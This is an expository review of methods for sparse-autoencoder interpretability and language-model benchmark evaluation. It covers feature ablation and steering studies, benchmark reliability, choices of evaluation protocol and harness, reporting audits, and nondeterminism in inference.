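Two features can point in the same direction but be active in different places. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. He used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into lists of numbers. He matched features one to one by decoder cosine, ablated a feature and its partner separately, and calculated:

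output error = (squared distance between the two changes in output) / (squared size of the first change)

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but by half as much only just passes.

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed, out of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
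| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but in the first setting 208 of the 512 pairs above that threshold failed. Similar directions were therefore necessary for passing these tests but not sufficient. Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every decoder direction the same but had the encoder activate them at the wrong times. All 640 pairs had a perfect decoder cosine, and none passed.

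Pairs are unlikely to have passed by accident, because none of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions. The share that passed depends on the chosen tolerance. In the first setting, it was 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5. Li tested only vision encoders, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

### What one steering strength hides

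Researchers commonly label a feature based on the texts that activate it, then check the label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the steering strength and compared a single feature with several features together and with random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or emotions. The model answered questions about its identity at five steering strengths, giving 96 answers at each. For scale, activations at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

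| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Someone who tried only −1000 would have confirmed the label, because suppressing the feature removed the disclaimers. But strengthening it removed them too, and at +500 the model often wrote about being deep in contemplation instead.

The standard check for broken text, which looks for loops and very short answers, flagged none of the answers at +500. A stricter check, which looks for varied vocabulary and few repeated phrases, passed only 12 of the 96, compared with 89 without steering. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner, with 89% of answers passing the stricter check. Suppressing a similar feature there reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, though the test used only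 three prompts. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, so it is unclear how common such switches are.

Steering with several features at once moves the activations further than steering with one feature at the same strength. Adding three nearly perpendicular directions at a strength of 500 each moves them by about 955 in total. In one comparison, steering with three Qwen features at +500 each put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 answers about recipes, engines and tyres, while steering with one of them at +500 put it into none of 45. At +1000, which gives roughly the same total movement as the three together, the single feature put it into 25 of 45. Comparing them at the same strength per feature therefore exaggerated the advantage of combining features.

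Suppressing the same three features together also made the model fill some answers with meaningless codes, as if completing a template. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 1 of 90 for the single feature and 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they caused more looping text. Suppressing the original three therefore seems to cause an unusual kind of damage, not just more damage. The rate of 7 in 72 is imprecise because four of the seven cases came from 12 answers to one recipe prompt.

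### Choosing features by score or by effect

Researchers often choose which feature to steer or ablate by scoring how well each feature's activity correlates with the behaviour they want to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such scores predict the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

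They compared two ways of predicting how an edit to a feature would change the output, across four pairs of models and autoencoders. A linear probe infers from natural prompts how the output varies with the feature's activity, while the model's gradient, as used in attribution patching, estimates the effect of the particular edit. Among ablations of single features that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

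Some of the probe's failures were predictions of no change. A probe that reads only the last position in a prompt predicts zero effect for a feature that is active only earlier, which counts as a miss whether the actual effect is positive or negative. The probe can therefore get the direction right less often than a coin toss would, even if its correlations aren't systematically reversed. Its estimates were also the wrong size, typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the gradient's.

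Guo and colleagues explain that natural prompts show how the output responds to the activations those prompts produce, while an intervention can produce activations that no observed prompt has produced. Two models could therefore behave identically on every observed prompt and respond in opposite ways to the same edit. In their tests, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed range of variation, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts. Correlation and intervention effect are different quantities, so a record should specify which one a feature's score estimates.

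### What belongs in a probe's record

A probe's layer matters because a label may be easy to read at one layer and hard to read at the next. The data split also matters, because a researcher who picks the layer with the best test score has used the test data to design the probe. Mei and Ma (2026) avoided this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* with a split of 1,200 training, 300 validation and 300 test prompts. They chose the layer, decision threshold and regularization (a penalty that limits how strongly a probe can rely on its inputs) without using the test prompts.

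They also found that, in all 27 autoencoders they tested, irrelevant context and formatting wrappers changed feature activity more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. The record should therefore also include the exact prompt template, even if the request inside it stays the same.

In a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels may come from its capacity to learn rather than from what the activations contain.

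Some vision models produce routing signals, which describe how they direct their computation, for instance which subnetworks handle an image. Adding these signals to a probe that already sees the model's confidence may improve its predictions of the model's errors. Liang and colleagues, whose work on choosing between versions of a probe came up earlier, built a stricter test of whether such a gain shows that routing contains extra information.

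They kept the real confidence values and routing signals but replaced the labels marking each answer right or wrong. They fitted a formula that predicts correctness from confidence alone on half the data, then used it to generate new labels for the other half. Routing can't add information about these labels beyond what confidence provides, because the formula never used it. The true gain from routing is therefore zero by construction (an exact null), and any reported gain is false.

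Small neural-network probes showed a gain in 528 of 1,920 evaluations, and linear probes showed none. Comparing real routing with shuffled routing, the usual safeguard, gave a false gain in 308 of the 1,920 neural-network evaluations. The main cause was keeping each probe from the training round with the best accuracy. In a test where every probe trained for 100 rounds, the selected round was on average 37 for the probe with routing and 18 for the confidence-only probe, whose predicted probabilities were still poor at that point. Replacing routing with random numbers produced false gains just as readily. Selecting the round by log loss instead removed all 528 gains and reduced the false gains over shuffled routing from 308 to 27.

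The corrected comparison, however, missed a weak routing signal that Liang and colleagues planted in two test settings, failing in all 20 attempts in each. A test that compared the result with many plausible reassignments of the routing signals found the planted signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. With real labels, this second test gave positive results in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe type and description of the output, all from five of the 22 model families. Real routing did not also reliably beat random numbers in any of the 12. There is therefore some evidence that routing contains extra information, but much less than the uncorrected probes suggested.

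### What shared benchmarks settle

*SAEBench* (2025) gives researchers one set of programs for scoring autoencoders, which removes many accidental differences between studies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, checked whether the scores are stable. He scored one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times, changing only the evaluation seed.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
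|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

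The last column shows the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be due to chance. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the features linked to one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for others. With 50 features, the difference in the last column is almost as large as the score itself. The top two rows both test how well a probe can classify text from a single feature. The 113-dataset version, which was the most reliable metric in the audit, also chooses its regularization by cross-validation, repeatedly testing on held-back parts of the training data.

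Two teams with identical SAEBench settings could get repeatable, comparable scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal and still learn little about which autoencoder is better. With 500 features, both scores got worse as autoencoders trained for longer. In a synthetic test where the true features were known, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal with ten features. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

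*AxBench* (2025) plays a similar role for steering, and its title claims that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". The methods that did better included prompting and steering with the difference between average activations with and without a concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it and claims in its title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. One difference is where the concepts come from. AxBench has a language model write responses that work in a given concept, while *Steering LLMs?* uses labels from Stack Exchange forums. Using the same rating scale doesn't settle which concepts to test, how to choose a feature for each or how strongly to steer, so the opposing claims don't come from repeating the same measurement.

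### Which variation is noise?

When the aim is to estimate a score, variation between seeds under one protocol is noise, and averaging reduces it. The record still has to specify which seed changed. Chanin's five runs changed the evaluation seed but kept the same autoencoder, so their spread doesn't include the variation from training a new one. In a separate test, he trained four similar designs with three seeds each. On nine metrics, a different design ranked first for each training seed, so a team that trained only one autoencoder per design would have picked its winner largely by chance.

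Variation between protocols doesn't average out in this way. Among those four designs, the rankings from sparse probing with one feature and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Training more autoencoders would make each ranking more precise but wouldn't make the two agree. Likewise, the five disclaimer rates in the steering experiment average 40%, which wasn't the rate at any strength tested. The 96 answers at each strength can be averaged, with some allowance for their coming from only eight prompts.

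Features themselves can't be averaged over seeds, because a feature that appears in one run may have no counterpart in another. Researchers can report how often each feature recurs across runs, or use that rate to select features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. An autoencoder built from the features that recurred least did much worse.

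## Should a field fix one protocol, vary it or only disclose it?

The right policy depends on the claim being made. A ranking of models needs a shared protocol, preferably with a check that the order holds under a few others. An estimate of the most a system can do needs the protocol that suits that system best. Disclosure is necessary in every case, but it only lets readers see which results they can compare, and there may be very few of these. Most standards fix some layers of the protocol and leave the rest open.

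### The case for fixing one protocol

In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, from six sources. Meta's Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored 59.4 and 60.2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but 67.6 and 78.6 in Meta's own figures. Both sources gave the models 25 worked examples, but Meta listed the answer options with letters, while the leaderboard compared the likelihoods of the answer texts. Someone who saw only one source would have thought the newer model either barely better or far ahead, depending on the source.

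Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI developed OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, to standardize evaluation on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It fixes the prompt wording, five hand-picked worked examples per benchmark, the input length limit and the choice of questions. For most of the larger benchmarks, it uses a sample of 1,000 questions drawn with a published random seed. HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard had already fixed their own protocols, but most developers did not follow them. Gu and colleagues think this was partly because the choices in those protocols were not explained, so they give a reason for each of their own.

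They also measured how much scores fall when some of those choices are fixed for every model. When software compares the likelihoods of whole answers, short answers have an advantage, and there are several ways to correct for length. Gu and colleagues tried four options on 15 models. The one they chose for ARC-Challenge was the best for only two thirds of the models, but using it for all of them lowered scores by just 0.2 points on average, compared with using each model's best option. The largest such loss on any benchmark was 1.1 points.

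Another reason HELM's creators used one plain prompt was to encourage models that people can use without "model-specific incantations", a phrase that *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) quotes from them. On this view, a model that needs a special prompt to do well has a fault that the score should reflect.

### Common ground for agents and circuits

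Agents are harder to standardize because so much depends on the software around them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, use the same outer program for everyone to assign tasks, score answers and log every model call and its cost. They let developers supply their own scaffold, which they define as the prompts, tools and control logic. Before this project, only two of its nine benchmarks had been run with a single scaffold on four or more of the models it covers.

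Because Kapoor and colleagues held the outer program constant, they could compare scaffolds as well as models. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. The researchers also logged costs. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracies were only two percentage points apart.

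In interpretability, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes the test and leaves researchers free to choose how they find a circuit. Its circuit track specifies four language models, the tasks, the division of the data, the corrupted prompt that goes with each clean one, and the output measure. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a ranking of components from which MIB builds them. MIB then calculates each circuit's faithfulness on private test prompts:

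faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit. MIB combines the results for all nine sizes, so nobody has to agree on a single threshold for including components.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and the best matched or beat the strongest existing methods on several tasks. That is a small turnout for a standard meant to serve a whole field, and some teams submitted results for only a few of the available model and task combinations.

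### What a standard can get wrong

A fixed protocol may suit some methods better than others. MIB tests a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from a corrupted prompt. On the indirect object identification task with GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 from the full model when its search used these replacement values and 0.29 when it used averages, where 0 is a perfect match. Some of that gap may exist because the first version searched under the same conditions as the test.

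The choice of summary score can also change which method wins. MIB has two summary scores, and Arad and colleagues report both. The area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size favors components that help the model reach the right answer, while the distance between that curve and 1 favors circuits that behave like the full model. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, a new method that filters out unstable connections beat plain attribution patching on the area score, 1.22 to 1.00. It lost on the distance score, where lower is better, 0.45 to 0.09. The private test set for this task has only 50 prompts, so the exact values are uncertain.

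A shared protocol also spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues tested several models with the official example-based agent for TAU-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. After spending about $1,000, they found from the logs that the agent's worked examples included questions from the test itself, so they discarded the results.

Even a sensible instruction can affect models unequally. AssistantBench, another web test, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient. Its score therefore partly reflects how literally it follows that instruction, which may not be what a reader wants to measure.

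### Varying the prompt: the DSPy and HELM study

Running each model under several protocols shows whether a result depends on the choice of protocol. Mizrahi and colleagues made an early call for this in 2024, after finding that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could alter both scores and rankings. Aali and colleagues applied the idea with larger changes to the prompt. They connected HELM to DSPy, a programming framework that assembles prompts from parts and can search for better ones, and tested six models on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions.

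They compared five kinds of prompt. The first is HELM's usual prompt, which in the version they used has no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. The second puts the same instruction into DSPy's layout, and the third also asks for step-by-step reasoning. The last two come from automatic searches, one for good worked examples and the other for both examples and instructions. The searches used separate training and validation questions, and HELM scored all the final answers in the same way. The table shows the average over all models and benchmarks, and two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

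| Prompt | Average of six models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| DSPy layout | 61.4% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| DSPy layout with reasoning | 66.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| Reasoning and selected examples | 66.5% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| Reasoning, selected examples and instructions | 66.2% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from asking the models to reason, which added 164 tokens to HELM's prompt. The prompts found by search added about 1,800 tokens and did no better on average. OpenAI's o3 Mini improved the least, probably because it already reasons before it answers. HELM's plain prompt had therefore given o3 Mini an advantage over models that reason only when asked, even though every model received the same prompt.

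When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of the new leads were tiny. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 points ahead. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the new lead is too small to be meaningful, but the disappearance of the 13-point gap is a real change. They also picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which favours lucky results. This had little effect on the average, since the best prompts raised scores by 6.1 points and the reasoning prompt alone raised them by 5.7.

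### The cost of variants, and who picks them

Trying more prompts is cheap for short questions but expensive for agents. Aali and colleagues' most expensive prompt search cost less than $10. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent attempts and could afford only one run of most combinations. Testing five variants of each would have cost roughly $200,000, even without repeated runs. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

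The choice of variants is a harder problem, because it can decide the result. In the table, o3 Mini leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by an average of 0.8 points on the two prompts without reasoning and trails by 3.9 points on the three with reasoning. An average over all five puts Claude ahead by two points, but that margin depends on how many prompts of each kind Aali and colleagues included. Reporting each group of similar prompts separately avoids this problem.

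### Letting each model use its best protocol

Someone deciding whether a model can do a job wants to know how it performs with a suitable prompt. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, scored 44.9% on MMLU-Pro with HELM's usual prompt and 68.6% with one found by search. A competent user would soon find a better prompt than HELM's, so the higher score is a better guide to what the model can contribute. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, since someone trying to misuse a model won't stop at the standard settings.

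The main argument for letting developers report results with their own harnesses, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3, is that a harness built around one model can hold another back. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on Terminal-Bench where a harness tuned for one model produced a lower score when its makers paired it with a different one. A shared harness could therefore understate the ability of every model it wasn't designed for.

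A best-protocol score is still only a lower limit on what a system can do. One honest success proves that the system can do a task, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right protocol yet. When Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of them. An evaluator therefore has to try several settings on separate practice tasks and use only the best one on the test.

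The serious weakness of this policy is that competitors rarely get the same amount of tuning. Aali and colleagues raised Qwen3 4B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.4% to 78.8% by searching for a better prompt. They compared this with scores on HELM's public leaderboard, including 78.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81.7% for GPT-4o. The comparison supports their point that a small model can look more competitive with a better prompt. But it doesn't show that Qwen3 4B follows instructions as well as DeepSeek-R1, because nobody had run the same search for DeepSeek-R1.

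Equal budgets would make such comparisons fairer, although models may not benefit equally from the same effort. On MMLU-Pro, where the searches had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, searching for both instructions and examples raised Qwen3 4B's score by 24 points and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 8. Budgets are also hard to define, because counting trials or dollars leaves out the months a company's engineers have already spent learning how its own model behaves. Aali and colleagues warn that prompt searches could encourage people to game leaderboards, and suggest reporting search budgets as one safeguard.

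### Disclosure without a standard

Zhang and colleagues ask for a "Harness Card" with each result instead of a single harness for every evaluation. They argue that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models, and that fixing one would shut out improvements in harnesses, which have produced large gains. Companies also compete partly through their harnesses and have little reason to give them up. The card has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance (its permissions and the points where a human must approve an action).

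With such cards, readers could group comparable published results and set aside any that depend on a harness feature they distrust. Researchers could also introduce new ideas without waiting for a committee to revise a standard.

However, the groups may be very small. Even three options under each of the seven headings would allow 2,187 different harnesses, so two fully disclosed results would seldom use the same one by chance. Gu and colleagues compared six sources of ARC-Challenge scores, which used at least four clearly different protocols. Only Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had fixed its protocol in advance, covered all seven models in their comparison. Zhang and colleagues accept that disclosure may not stop people from picking a harness that makes their model look better. For comparisons between models, they ask evaluators to hold the harness constant or vary it in a crossed design.

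### Which policy suits which claim?

| Claim | Suitable policy | What to report beside the result | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model ranks above another | One shared protocol, plus a few alternatives for every model | Whether the order holds under each alternative | The shared protocol suits one of the models |
| This is the most a system can do | The best protocol found for that system, chosen on separate data | The tuning budget and the settings that failed | Too little tuning makes the system look weak |
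| Systems have improved over the years | One frozen protocol with a version number | Results for some older models under both versions whenever it changes | The test becomes too easy, or the harness becomes outdated |
| A model works by this mechanism | Many defensible analyses of the same model and task | The share of analyses that support the explanation | The analyst chooses only analyses that agree |

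A high MIB score is useful but not sufficient support for a claim about a mechanism. MIB tests which search method finds more faithful circuits under one set of conditions, but an explanation should also hold under other conditions a competent analyst might choose. In Mahale's circuit study, analysts still disagreed most of the time when any single choice was fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, proposes a framework that evaluates such claims along five dimensions. It also describes the field's standards as still evolving, which is a reason not to settle on one protocol for explanations yet.

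### Where the policies combine

A field can combine these policies by applying them to different layers of the protocol, holding constant whatever isn't being compared. Kapoor and colleagues fix the tasks and scoring but vary the scaffold. MIB fixes the test but not the search method. ARC Prize takes a similar approach with its two labelled scores.

OLMES is a fixed standard that lets each model use the better of two protocols. It runs every model with both lettered options and likelihood scoring and keeps the higher score, because neither format works for all models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance with lettered options but above it with likelihood scoring. Llama3-70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with likelihoods. Every model gets the same two attempts, so none gets more tuning than another.

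OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and not written reasoning or open-ended answers. Its fixed menu of two formats is manageable for those questions, but nobody could list every reasonable harness for an agent. The nearest equivalent for agents is a fixed tuning budget, which would let each developer look for a suitable harness within the same limit.

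### Where they conflict

Two models can rank differently when they share a protocol than when each uses its own best protocol. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's usual prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each had its best prompt. The more relevant comparison for a buyer depends on whether its staff will type plain questions or refine their prompts, but a leaderboard sorted by a single column can show only one of these rankings.

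Tracking progress conflicts with testing systems at their best, because a frozen protocol becomes outdated. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic engineers' view that a harness's assumptions go out of date faster than models improve. Updating the harness keeps the estimate of ability current but breaks the trend line, unless evaluators rerun enough older models to link the two versions. OLMES has a mild form of this problem. During OLMo-7B-0424's training, its MMLU score with lettered options stayed near chance until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its likelihood score. A curve that always shows the better score switches measures at that point, so part of the later rise comes from learning the test's format.

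Disclosure can also conflict with best-protocol testing. A company may get its best result with a harness that it sells and doesn't want competitors to copy. If it publishes the score and keeps the harness private, outsiders learn what the product can do but not how much of the result comes from the model. Testing with a public harness would help them judge the model's contribution, but it wouldn't show the product at its best.

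## Does recording the protocol make results reproducible in practice?

Recording the protocol makes it easier to find out why two results differ, but there is little direct evidence that it makes results reproducible. Most public records omit even basic settings. Two runs with the same recorded settings can still give different results, because computers round numbers as they calculate and companies update the models they host.

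### What public records contain

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that gathers published evaluation results and flags missing information. Their June 2026 audit covered 101,955 results from 30 organizations, grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of these combinations.

The only basic settings for an ordinary test are the temperature and a limit on answer length. An agent test also needs an evaluation plan and a statement of its limits. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent test had either of the extra entries. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

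Some of these gaps may come from how the tool collects results. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix but the tool took the score from a leaderboard, the setting counts as missing. Evaluators also can't control some settings. For example, OpenAI doesn't let users choose a temperature for GPT-5 when it reasons. However, a combination can pass the check without a random seed or a hardware description, so even the 3.5% that passed are not necessarily reproducible.

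In the audit, the median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for (10.7%). But the audit's tool drew on automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions, and the creators of the benchmarks without them may have documented their work well elsewhere.

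### When two organizations test the same model

Readers can rarely check a score against a second source, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. When several parties reported results, the tool warns readers if the scores differ by more than 5% and lists any recorded settings that differ. It flagged 94 of the 181 groups in which several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the three published scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

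The audit also reports that only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters had a flagged difference. This rate is lower than the 94 out of 181 because it covers about 900 pairs, while only 181 groups had scores to compare. For most of the pairs, the organizations had apparently not reported the same metric, so there was nothing to flag.

A flag doesn't show that the protocols differed in a way that matters, because the 5% threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. Suppose two organizations test the same model, whose true accuracy is 70%, on separate samples of 200 questions. Their scores will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time, even with identical protocols. With 10,000 questions each, a three-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but the tool would not flag it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

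A better flag would compare each gap with the uncertainty of the two scores. AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to estimate that uncertainty with generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty. NIST tested the method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it was often more precise than current techniques. But a reader who has only a percentage can't apply the method, because it requires at least the number of questions, and preferably the result for each one.

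Some of the flagged gaps may also come from comparing different models. In the largest example Reuel and colleagues give, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 models range from 1 to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't specify which size either organization tested.

### A common format for results

Many of the audited results came from a public collection that anyone can add to. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes this collection and introduces its format. Each record lists who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means. A second file can hold the prompts, answers and scores for individual questions. Programs convert the output of three common harnesses, including HELM and EleutherAI's, into this format.

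Batzner and colleagues give each run a random identifier rather than a fingerprint of its settings, because two runs with the same recorded settings may still differ in something that nobody recorded. A fingerprint would merge such runs, but random identifiers keep both visible and let later researchers decide which are duplicates. For example, the collection can hold both of LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, each with the name of its harness. Contributors can't edit a record after the maintainers accept it, so a correction becomes a new record that points to the old one.

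The description of the metric matters because one name can cover several calculations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Here L is the model's total prediction error over the text, and N is the text's length, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. On the same text and with the same total error, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who compared one paper's 5.47 with another's 8.79 might wrongly conclude that compressing the model had damaged it.

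Collecting records in one place also reveals patterns that a single score hides. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code harness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With the CORE-Agent harness, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. A reader with both records can see that changing the harness reverses the models' order and that the four runs cost between $87 and $412.

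Contributors can't record information they never had, whatever the format. All the records in the collection include the model's name, but averaged over the 31 kinds of source, only 27% include the service that ran it and 23% include the temperature. Across all individual results, the service is missing or marked unknown in 98%.

### NIST's draft guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on what evaluators should record. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Reuel and colleagues' bibliography lists it under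 the title of a different NIST guideline, on the misuse of AI models, so it is easier to find by number.

In July 2026, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to the draft, AI 800-2, and several other sources for problems specific to agents, such as harness design. The NIST center that wrote the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is too early to tell whether the guidance has changed what evaluators record.

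### One recipe run twice

Batzner and colleagues tested how well results can be reproduced from a detailed public record. They took HELM's published results for three older open models on fourteen benchmarks, reran the same protocols on their own machines, and compared the scores question by question. The scores largely agreed for most of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but the exceptions show that even a good record can leave out details that affect the results.

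On one benchmark, where the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product, the two runs had no questions in common. Both used the same recipe, seed and input files, and they numbered their questions the same way, so all 1,000 identifiers matched. But a newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order before the software drew its sample. Batzner and colleagues found this because their format stores a hash of each question's text. They then ran HELM with the old and new sets of libraries and recovered both lists of questions.

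On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's published answers from Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero, while the answers from the new run had text and sometimes scored points. The original answers were empty because each began with a line break, and the recipe set the software to stop at the first one. The new answers probably differed because the model ran locally, whereas the original run used a commercial service. The recipe left the field for the service blank, so Batzner and colleagues had to identify it from HELM's old code and logs.

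A third benchmark, WikiFact, tests factual knowledge and uses random sampling, and about 92% of its scores agreed. Two runs can agree this often mostly because both are wrong. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on each run, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 92% when p = 0.04. The record also specified five answers per question, but the published file contained only one.

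Batzner and colleagues needed the detailed records to find these causes, but the records alone did not make the results reproducible. Some smaller differences remain unexplained.

### Rounding, addition and other people's requests

Even a complete list of settings may not determine a model's answer. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order can affect the result because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number.

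At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

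The company traced the differences to batching. A server saves time by processing several requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up its long sums. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the result. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model writes, and every later token is then based on different text.

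Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, this increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Someone who runs an open model can accept that delay, but a customer of a hosted service can't record the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

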